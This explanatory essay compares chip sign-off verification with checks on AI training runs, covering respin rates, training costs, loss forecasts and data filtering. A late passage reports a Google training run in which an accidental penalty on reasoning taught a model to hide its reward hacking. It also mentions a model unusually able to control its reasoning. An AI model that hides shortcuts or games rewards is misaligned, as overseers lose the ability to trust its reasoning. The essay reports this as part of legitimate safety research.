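It is less clear how long the fault delayed Blackwell. In *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*, Oreskovic (2024) cites an earlier press report of a delay of three months or more, but adds that shipping in the fourth quarter was still within Nvidia's announced plans. Reuters reported that Nvidia had originally promised to ship in the second quarter. The delay may not have cost Nvidia much. The Next Platform argued that customers who couldn't get Blackwell would buy Nvidia's previous generation, because no rival could supply comparable chips in such numbers.

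### Ice Lake and Sapphire Rapids: repeated revisions

Intel's Ice Lake server chips ran late. They launched in April 2021, 28 months after the first chips powered on, and SemiAnalysis counted six revisions before they shipped. Nvidia, which has its own extensive verification system, often gets from first power-on to launch in less than a year.

Sapphire Rapids, the next generation, first powered on in June 2020. By mid-2022 it had been through twelve versions, or steppings, and Intel was still revising it. The sequence was A0, A1, B0, C0, C1, C2, D0, E0, E2, E3, E4, E5. By the usual convention, a new letter means the transistor layers have changed and a new number means only the wiring has. If Intel followed that convention, four of the eleven revisions were all-layer respins and seven were metal-only.

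SemiAnalysis blames weak verification and validation for most of the trouble. A reader commented on the article that Sapphire Rapids was harder to verify than Nvidia's chips because it had more kinds of specialised circuit. Both could be true, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a team was careless or its chip was hard to verify.

### The Pentium: a fault in customers' hands

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his computer was making small mistakes in division. The cause was its Intel Pentium processor, which divided quickly by looking up part of each step in a table. Five of the entries it could reach contained 0 when they should have contained 2. Most divisions never used those entries, but dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 did, and the chip gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

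Random testing had little chance of finding this. Only about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers gave a wrong answer, so a team would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error, far more than a simulator of the time could run. Intel's engineers found the fault in mid-1994, when they could test physical chips, and prepared a correction for later versions, but customers already had many Pentiums by then.

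Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed them. After weeks of bad publicity it offered them to everybody, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million (about $1 billion in today's money) for replacements and unsaleable stock. Correcting the masks was a small part of the expense, because mask sets cost far less then than they do now.

The episode also changed how companies checked arithmetic. Formal proof can catch an error that affects only one pair of numbers in nine billion. AMD, Intel's main rival, brought in specialists who used a computer to help prove that the K5 processor's division procedure was correct. Intel made formal proof a regular part of checking its arithmetic circuits. For the Core i7, released in 2008, its engineers made proof the main check on the part of the processor that carries out instructions, and dropped coverage-driven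 simulation for that part. The work took about twenty person-years, which is a lot for one component but little compared with the cost of another recall.

### Which loss is largest

For most chips, even a modest delay can cost more than the masks. Suppose a company employs 100 engineers at $200,000 a year each and waits four months for corrected chips. It pays them $6.7 million over that time, three times the price of a 28 nm mask set. Some of them will have other work to do, but the company also loses sales and may lose customers. SemiAnalysis says that revising masks is not a big expense for Intel, whose volumes are huge, but that the delays badly hurt its ability to compete. It also says such delays ended chip projects at Meta and Microsoft.

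The cost of a month's delay therefore depends on the competition. Nvidia's customers had few alternatives to waiting or buying its older chips, while Intel's could buy from AMD. Public accounts record write-downs and recall charges but not lost sales, so nobody outside these companies can say exactly how much the delays cost.

A failure in the field is potentially the worst, because the company has to deal with every chip it has sold. It is also the least likely, since most faults that survive sign-off show up when engineers test the first chips. Masks are the largest loss mainly when a simple chip is made in small volumes on an expensive process. One example is a mining chip whose first version fails but can be corrected quickly.

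This weakens the popular account that chip designers are careful because masks are expensive. Intel took up formal proof in the 1990s, when masks were cheap, because it was afraid of selling another faulty processor. Even if masks were free, a company would still have to wait months for corrected chips and face a recall if a fault got through. An argument for AI safety checks that rests on the price of masks leaves out most of a chip company's reasons for checking.

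### How often the first tapeout succeeds

The main evidence on how often designs need a respin is a survey that Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group run every two years. They ask engineers how many times a project went through manufacturing before it reached production. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) reports a first-silicon success rate of about 30% over twenty years and 24% in 2022. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* covers the 2024 results, and Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) has the latest results.

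| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | about 30% | about two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

Siemens EDA reports that the 2026 survey had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on chips with fixed circuits, known as IC/ASIC projects. The other 284 worked with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which customers can rewire after manufacture, so their projects don't involve ordering masks. The 5% refers to the IC/ASIC group. If all 320 answered, about 16 people reported success on the first attempt. With 320 answers, the margin of error is roughly two and a half percentage points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole fall from 14%.

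According to the survey, logic and functional flaws have remained the leading cause of respins. In 2022, design errors were the most common source of those flaws, and engineers often complained of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications. Only functional verification could have found most of these flaws before tapeout, since DRC and LVS do not check for them.

Faults in analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals rather than ones and zeros, were also common, affecting nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates. Only about 16% of the analogue cases were on processes of 7 nm or below, so respins also happen on smaller chips and older processes. By 2026, respondents also attributed respins to firmware (the software built into a device), security, power and timing.

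Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, published on a Siemens training site, describes how a product can pass every separate check and still be faulty. Each block may be correct, the tests may reach full coverage, and the software may start up in emulation, but the failure appears only when the parts work together under real conditions, perhaps because two teams made different assumptions that neither wrote down.

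### Problems with the survey

Siemens sells verification tools, so it benefits when engineers believe that verification is in trouble. Siemens EDA wrote the questions for the 2024 survey and analysed the answers, while Wilson Research Group ran it. To reduce bias, Siemens left its sales teams' customer list out of the sample. That deals with one source of bias, but Siemens still chose which results to emphasise.

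The change in recruitment is a bigger problem for anyone comparing the years. Up to 2022, Siemens found participants through industry lists, including the membership of its own training site. From 2024 it used a sample provider and screened people for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as measurements of the same population. The newer surveys seem to include more people responsible for whole systems, who may notice faults that a specialist in one block would not. (The original 2024 report describes a random sample from purchased industry lists, which is hard to square with the later account.)

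Comparisons within a single method are more reliable. Success fell from about 30% to 24% under the old method, and from 14% to 5% under the new one. The drop from 24% to 14% may partly reflect the change in who answered. The 2024 figure is also somewhat uncertain because many participants skipped certain questions that year. In 2026, most questions had a non-response rate of 5% or less.

The mix of designs also affects the success rate, and the 2026 sample had an especially large share of processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to verify. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 4% of accelerator projects and 20% of all others succeed first time. If accelerators make up 40% of the sample, the overall rate is 13.6%. If they make up 90%, it is 5.6%, although neither group has become worse. The real shift was probably smaller, but it could account for some of the fall in first-time success.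 Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, says that the study does not establish a cause.

A respin also isn't always a failure. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another supplier of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. Some companies that build advanced chips for their own use budget for respins from the start. For a company in a hurry, the first chips are the fastest test of the design, so it may be sensible to tape out with faults it expects to correct later. The survey doesn't separate such projects from those that were supposed to work first time and didn't.

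### What the falling rate says about gates

The 5% figure doesn't prove that sign-off fails, because one serious fault is enough to cause a respin, and the survey doesn't count the faults that engineers removed beforehand. Suppose a design starts with 400 serious faults, and the checks have a 99.7% chance of catching each one, independently of the rest. The chance of catching all 400 is 0.997^400, or about 30%. If designs become more complicated and start with 1,000 serious faults, the chance that the same checks catch them all is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that the success rate could fall from 30% to 5% without the checks getting worse.

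The survey also can't show that sign-off works. That would take a comparison group of similar projects that skipped it, and no company is likely to risk a mask set to provide one. The best available evidence is indirect. Engineers find many faults before tapeout that would otherwise have reached the chip, and companies that pay for their own mistakes spend about half of project time on verification. They may spend too much time on it or check the wrong things, but it is hard to believe they would all keep paying for checks that achieved nothing.

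The figures do show that passing a gate is weak evidence that a complicated design has no serious faults. Most chip projects need another attempt, even though the engineers have decades of practice, can inspect the whole design before they commit, and work for companies that lose money when they are wrong. Someone who sets up a pre-run gate for AI should therefore expect dangerous faults to get through it, even if the checks are good.

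Chip companies can tolerate this because they can still find faults after tapeout. They test the first chips before selling any, and a fault they find then costs them money and delays the chip but does not reach a customer. The Pentium's fault cost so much because Intel had already sold the chips when its engineers found it.

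## What a failed training run costs and what labs test first

Chip engineers wait months for the first physical chips to test. A developer can test a model during training and stop the run if the results look bad, so a faulty run often costs much less than a full one.

### The price of a final training run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so outsiders estimate it from the amount of computing. Denain and Wu use this formula:

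cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per processor-hour

The operations are the additions and multiplications that training requires. Utilisation is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that it achieves. It is well below one because processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training on Nvidia H800 processors, each of which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

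Marin is a convenient example because it publishes its code, data and training logs. Its largest model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that pre-training finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so this run took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per processor-hour, that is 2.8 million processor-hours, or $5.6 million. The full range of Denain and Wu's assumptions gives $3 million to $14 million.

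Frontier companies spend far more. The table shows Denain and Wu's estimates for three companies. Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it and covers several models.

| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
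| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The research spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from the documents they filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched the spending to models released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's research months before release. They then ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, rent and any undisclosed amounts of computing.

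The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that stage. Final runs would still be a minority of the spending under any of these assumptions.

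Companies have spent much more since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show what one training run costs.

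A run's size and length give a rough price. A forum comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. If a company rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each, it pays $4.8 million a day, or $480 million for 100 days. With 300,000 processors, the run would cost about $1.4 billion. A reasonable guess is therefore that the largest runs of late 2026 cost between $500 million and $1.5 billion.

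By the time a developer is ready to start its final run, it has already spent most of its research computing budget. A safety check at that point can't recover that money. In chip design, too, most of the money has usually been spent before tapeout, because masks account for a minority of a project's cost.

### Paying by the day

A chip company commits the full price of its masks when it orders them, whereas an AI developer spends its training budget day by day. Suppose a run costs $500 million over 100 days, or $5 million a day, and a bug has been scrambling part of the training data since the start. If engineers notice the bug on day 20, they have wasted $100 million, compared with the full $500 million if they notice it only when they test the finished model.

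If a fault enters partway through a run, the lab can restart from the last sound checkpoint. It then wastes only the daily cost of the run multiplied by the number of days between that checkpoint and the discovery of the fault.

| Fault enters | Last sound checkpoint | Engineers find the fault | Money wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | none | Day 20 | $100 million |
| Day 0 | none | Day 100 | $500 million |
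| Day 60 | Day 59 | Day 63 | $20 million |
| Day 60 | Day 59 | Day 100 | $205 million |

The developer also loses time. A team that restarts on day 20 finishes on day 120, and one that restarts on day 100 finishes on day 200. Sometimes engineers can repair a fault without returning to an earlier point in the run, and then they lose less than the table shows.

In this example, if monitoring would have caught the bug on day 20 anyway, catching it with a check before the run saves $100 million rather than $500 million. The better a developer's monitoring, the less money the developer saves by checking beforehand. A chip company doesn't have this alternative because it can't monitor a circuit before the circuit exists.

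Stopping on day 20 saves the remaining $400 million only if the company can use the processors for another run, experiments or serving customers. A company that owns its processors, or has rented them for several years, pays for them whether or not a particular run continues. In 2026 other uses were easy to find. Epoch AI describes a tight market in which rents had risen by about 30% by May. Companies could also readily rent processors to one another. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay xAI, a rival developer, up to $15 billion a year for the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 processors.

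Data centre contracts are much harder to reverse than the training runs inside the data centres. According to Epoch AI, a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The $38 billion would pay for 76 runs at $500 million each. If demand for AI fell, the owner could rent out the servers only at a loss and would still have to pay for the building and its power supply. Companies sign these contracts years before they know which models they will train there, so data centres are the first place to look for AI's closest financial equivalent to a mask order. A safety check when the contracts are signed would have even less to examine than one just before training.

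Developers also have a reason not to tie up their computers in one run for too long. A company that starts later can use better algorithms and newer chips, and may overtake one that started earlier. Suppose algorithms and chips improve at a steady combined rate *g*, and a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length *T* has to start *T* before that date, with worse methods the earlier it starts, so its value is proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*). This is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is about 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in the inputs, it could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months. Training times have grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and on that trend the largest runs would reach the best length around 2027.

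### Faults that appear during training

Engineers follow a run mainly through its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. Perplexity puts the same measure on another scale. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 10.

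During training, a model's loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly, but sometimes it jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model announced in 2022, the loss spiked about twenty times. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike didn't return. To check whether bad data was the cause, they also trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint. No spike appeared, which suggests that the spikes came from particular data combined with a particular state of the weights. Google's smaller models trained with the same recipe had no spikes, so trial runs had given no warning.

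Meta had more trouble with hardware when it trained OPT-175B, also released in 2022, on 992 processors. In two months its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures and replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss began to climb out of control, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. By 2024 Meta could recover from such failures with little manual work. Its largest Llama 3 model trained on up to 16,384 processors, and over one 54-day period the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and the processors still spent more than 90% of the time training.

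Loss spikes have also become avoidable. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a spike. Two smaller models in the same family also had none. The report lists several design features that keep the numbers inside a network within a safe range. A developer who judges by older runs may therefore overestimate the risk for newer ones.

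Marin had a harder case with an earlier model of 32 billion weights. The team mostly reused a recipe that had worked for a model a quarter of the size. According to Marin's retrospective, the recipe largely transferred, but the larger model had more spikes than the trials and became unstable between steps 70,000 and 80,000. Several attempts to stabilize it failed. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team then copied the existing weights into a slightly different architecture and continued training. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. An equivalent repair to a chip would mean redesigning part of the circuit while the factory was making it.

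Subtler faults than these visible ones can persist for weeks because the run appears to be going well. OpenAI's engineers described one in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a recorded discussion from 2025. During the run, the program crashed perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, and the engineers were investigating several errors that seemed to have separate causes. When they voted on the most likely explanation, the correct one got the fewest votes. It was a bug in the function that sums lists of numbers in PyTorch, a widely used library that OpenAI had not written. The bug appeared only with certain data, and fixing it resolved all the errors. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, remarked that a fault this rare is easy to dismiss.

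In May 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeated rumours of routing and rounding errors in large training runs. Both kinds of error can certainly happen. Routing matters in models like Marin's largest, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. If the rule that assigns tokens to experts uses a whole passage at once, later words can influence how the model processes earlier ones. During training the model then gets hints about the next word that it won't have in use, so its loss is misleadingly low and the finished model performs worse than expected.

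Rounding errors arise because developers save time by storing numbers with few digits. In one common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 gives 256 because the format cannot represent 257, so a program that adds up a thousand ones never gets past 256. Engineers normally avoid this by keeping running totals in a more precise format. But a training program has many totals, and a mistake in one may only make the model slightly worse.

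One of the GPT-4.5 engineers guessed that when a run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Stopping at every alarm would therefore waste a lot of computing, but some alarms signal real faults that would continue if the lab never stopped a run.

A run can also go as planned and still produce a model that few customers want. GPT-4.5 was much larger than its predecessors and expensive to operate. In its API, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text as it did for GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output text. It withdrew the model from the API within five months. Debugging would not have prevented this, because the mistake, if it was one, was in the choice of what to train.

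### Trial runs and single changes

Before a final run, developers test the training recipe on smaller models. A trial with a thousandth of the computing power can show whether a model learns faster with a new optimiser (the rule that turns the model's errors into changes in its weights), or whether more programming data improves the code it writes. OpenAI's engineers said they made several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5 to reduce the risk of the final run.

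Engineers usually change one thing at a time. If they alter the optimiser and the data together and the model gets worse, they can't tell which change was responsible. Testing ten changes separately takes eleven trials, including one of the original recipe for comparison, while testing every combination would take 2^10, or 1,024. Testing changes separately misses those that help alone but do harm together, so developers usually also test the complete recipe before they commit to it.

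Trials can also miss problems because they are smaller than the final run. Some improvements fade as models grow, and some faults appear only in large runs, as PaLM's loss spikes did. GPT-4.5 needed more processors than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the engineers trained it across several. A trial in a single cluster could not have exposed faults in the connections between them. Larger trials expose more of these problems but cost more, and a full-size trial would cost as much as the run itself.

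Developers therefore keep testing after training begins. Marin trained its first model, which has 8 billion weights, at a high learning rate for long periods and occasionally lowered the rate quickly. A high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating, which hides part of what the model has learned. Lowering the rate lets them settle, so the team could see how good the model was before training ended.

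Developers also change the recipe during the run. Dial's chart of the 535-billion-weight run marks a change in how the processors exchanged data, an update to the mix of training data, a second phase with another mix, and two increases in the length of text the model could handle, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then to 65,000. Stages like the last two are routine, and developers often plan them in advance. A chip company, by contrast, freezes its layout before sign-off, and the foundry prints exactly what the engineers checked. A pre-run gate that approved a training recipe would need a rule for which later changes require a new approval.

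### Forecasting the loss

Trial runs can also predict a number. For a fixed recipe, loss falls with computing along a smooth curve called a scaling law, often written as

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the number of operations. *E* is a floor that no amount of computing would get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *b* are constants that engineers estimate from small runs.

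In this invented example, the floor is 1.6. A developer trains three small models and finds that the second tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss 80% as much as the first. If that ratio holds, the developer can fill in the last two rows without training more models.

| Operations | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.100 (measured) | |
| 10^20 | 2.800 (measured) | 0.300 |
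| 10^21 | 2.560 (measured) | 0.240 |
| 10^22 | 2.368 (forecast) | 0.192 |
| 10^23 | 2.214 (forecast) | 0.154 |

The three small runs together use about 1% as much computing as the largest run. Real forecasts use more trial runs, because with only three, random variation in any one would distort the forecast.

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction, made soon after the run began and without using its early results, was accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often the model would solve certain programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one test of reasoning about past decisions, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones,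 but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI published its forecast along with the result, so outsiders had to take its word that the forecast came first. Marin publishes its predictions before the run, which is called preregistration. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives a predicted loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion weights and a training budget of 10^23 operations. The actual loss was lower, but within 1% of the prediction according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), so it must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25.

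Another Marin forecast was even more accurate. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, which describes a family of Marin models, covers a run of the same size for a model with 25 billion weights. The team predicted the run's final loss to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the run's computing. The team also forecast scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics by predicting the loss and then using the relation between loss and test scores in other models.

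An error of 1% matters because the loss changes so slowly at this scale. In the invented example, 1% of the final loss is 0.022, about as much as the loss would fall if the developer used 45% more computing. An error of 0.2% corresponds to about 8% more computing. By this standard, the Delphi forecast was very good and the forecast for the 129-billion-weight model was decent.

The direction of the forecast error also matters. Developers welcome a model that turns out more capable than forecast, but the same result should concern anyone who approved the run because they expected the model to be too weak to be dangerous.

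Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public prediction of the 535-billion-weight model's final score on Paloma, a standard benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was matching the team's predictions and going "almost boringly well".

A forecast also helps engineers find faults. If the loss is higher than predicted, something may be wrong with the data or the code, even if the curve looks smooth. If it is much lower, the model may have access to information it shouldn't, as with the routing error described above. Comparing the run with a forecast is the closest thing in AI training to a chip designer's sign-off check. An outsider could enforce this check by requiring the developer to register a prediction and stop if the run departs from it by more than a stated amount,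 but the rule would protect the developer's money, which the developer already wants to protect.

### When the recipe changes

A scaling law holds only for the recipe that produced it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and proposed that developers use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the old line to November 2026 would have given a loss about 0.1 too high. That is several times the error in Marin's forecasts, though the comparison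 is loose because the data are different.

A fixed training recipe could hardly produce such a change. In the invented example, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by less than the one before, so a sevenfold acceleration would take an enormous increase in computing. Better methods are a more likely cause. gw disputes that the data show anything surprising, noting that Brockman described OpenAI's model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and caught up quickly.

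*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes problems with the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and a tokenization change in 2024 couldn't easily explain a break in 2026.

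Whichever explanation is right, a regulator couldn't safely have used the trend of past models to predict the next one. The developer can run trials with the new recipe, so its forecast is more reliable than an outsider's. An outsider who wants to check that forecast needs access to the trial results.

Even an accurate forecast of loss covers only pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes the company's equivalent curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss in OpenAI's data, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. He also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer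 on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Dangerous behaviour is even harder to forecast, because a developer first has to find a way to measure it.

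## Whether a model's safety can be checked before it exists

Chip engineers can inspect the layout itself at sign-off, but anyone checking a model before its final training run has to infer its behaviour from the data, training code, reward rules and settings, or from smaller and earlier models.

Chip designers also start with code rather than a layout, but they can check each conversion, from code to gates and from gates to shapes, against the previous step. Training converts data and code into weights, but no tool can examine those inputs for a frontier model and prove that the resulting model will refuse to help with a weapon, or even that it will add correctly.

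### A counterpart for each check

| Chip check | Nearest counterpart in training | Possible before the run? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-rule check (DRC) | Automatic checks on data and settings | Yes | Rules that separate safe recipes from dangerous ones |
| Layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) | Comparing code, data and rewards with the approved plan | Mostly | A plan that covers everything that matters |
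| Timing and power analysis | Forecasts of speed, memory use and loss | Yes | A reliable link from these numbers to safety |
| Equivalence check and formal proof | None for a large model | No | A way to derive behaviour from a recipe |
| Functional verification | Behavioural tests | Only on trial models and earlier models | The model itself, and a written standard of safe behaviour |

The counterpart of DRC is the easiest check to build. Software can confirm that every data file is intact, that no document appears twice, that the learning rate is within an agreed range, and that the training data contains no questions from the tests the developer will use later. Two teams running the same checks on the same files would get the same results.

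However, a foundry's rules come from experience of what its factory can print, and nobody has comparable evidence about which training settings produce a safe model. A regulator could limit the number of virology papers in the training data, and software could enforce that limit exactly, but the regulator would be guessing at what the limit should be.

Automatic checks can also have bugs. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, its engineers tried to remove training text that overlapped with their test questions, but a bug left some of it in. By the time they noticed, they considered retraining too expensive, so they estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores and published the estimate.

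The counterpart of LVS compares the run with the plan. Engineers can compute checksums of the approved code and data, then confirm that the training computers have loaded the same files. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to continue the comparison during training. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data, and an inspector repeats short stretches of the run to see whether training from one checkpoint produces the next.

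Rewards are harder to compare. In mathematics, a reward may come from a short program that an inspector can read. In other subjects, it often comes from another neural network, and the inspector can confirm that the developer installed the right network but still not know everything it will reward.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google found that one of its own training runs did not match its plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of cheating. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Google therefore avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning.

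Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

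If those features are a fair measure of hacking, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by its wording would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

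A check before training could have caught this fault. If the plan allows graders to see only the final answer, software can inspect the text each grader receives and stop the run if that text contains any reasoning. This test is as definite as LVS and costs almost nothing, but it works only if somebody has put the rule in the plan. Otherwise the run would match the plan and still train the model to hide its shortcuts, much as a layout can match a schematic that contains the wrong gate.

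### The missing standard

Neither functional verification of chips nor safety testing of AI models has a complete standard, but a chip's specification usually settles much of what a test should expect. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 has one correct answer. Testers may not agree on how a model should answer a question about how a virus spreads, because it could come from a nurse or from someone planning an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, but these are written in ordinary language and contain many principles that the model has to weigh against each other. Two competent testers could therefore read the same document and disagree about whether a reply was a fault.

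A standard can be numerical instead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its illustration, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

Behavioural tests can't come close to verifying that number. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a year, and each has the same small chance of leading to such an event. The model meets the standard only if that chance is below 10^-16. To be 95% confident of this, a tester would need about 3 × 10^16 harmless results, or 30 million years' worth of requests. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues argue in their sketch that the model is incapable of causing such harm, and support the claim with tests of its abilities. Before training,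 the developer would have to forecast those abilities.

Testers also keep discovering new properties to test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make its reasoning less reliable as evidence. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet, so a safety check before training could not have included it.

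### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to influence a model before it exists is to control its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on ordinary data and others on data without text about biological threats. In one version of the filter, a list of terms flagged suspicious documents and a classifier selected which of them to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

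The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, in as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. This resistance matters most for models with published weights, which anyone can train further.

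The protection had a large gap, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Larger models might also work out some of that information from ordinary biology and chemistry, but a model of 6.9 billion weights is too small to show whether they would.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a weaker effect in August 2025. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, and accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so they described this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't show how the filter would work on a model that knew much more.

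Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training computation by a factor of 7,000. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but their largest models were still much smaller than frontier models.

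Training data can shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. Models trained with additional documents in which AI systems behaved well chose misaligned actions in 9% of test cases, compared with 45% for models trained without the added documents. Further training reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

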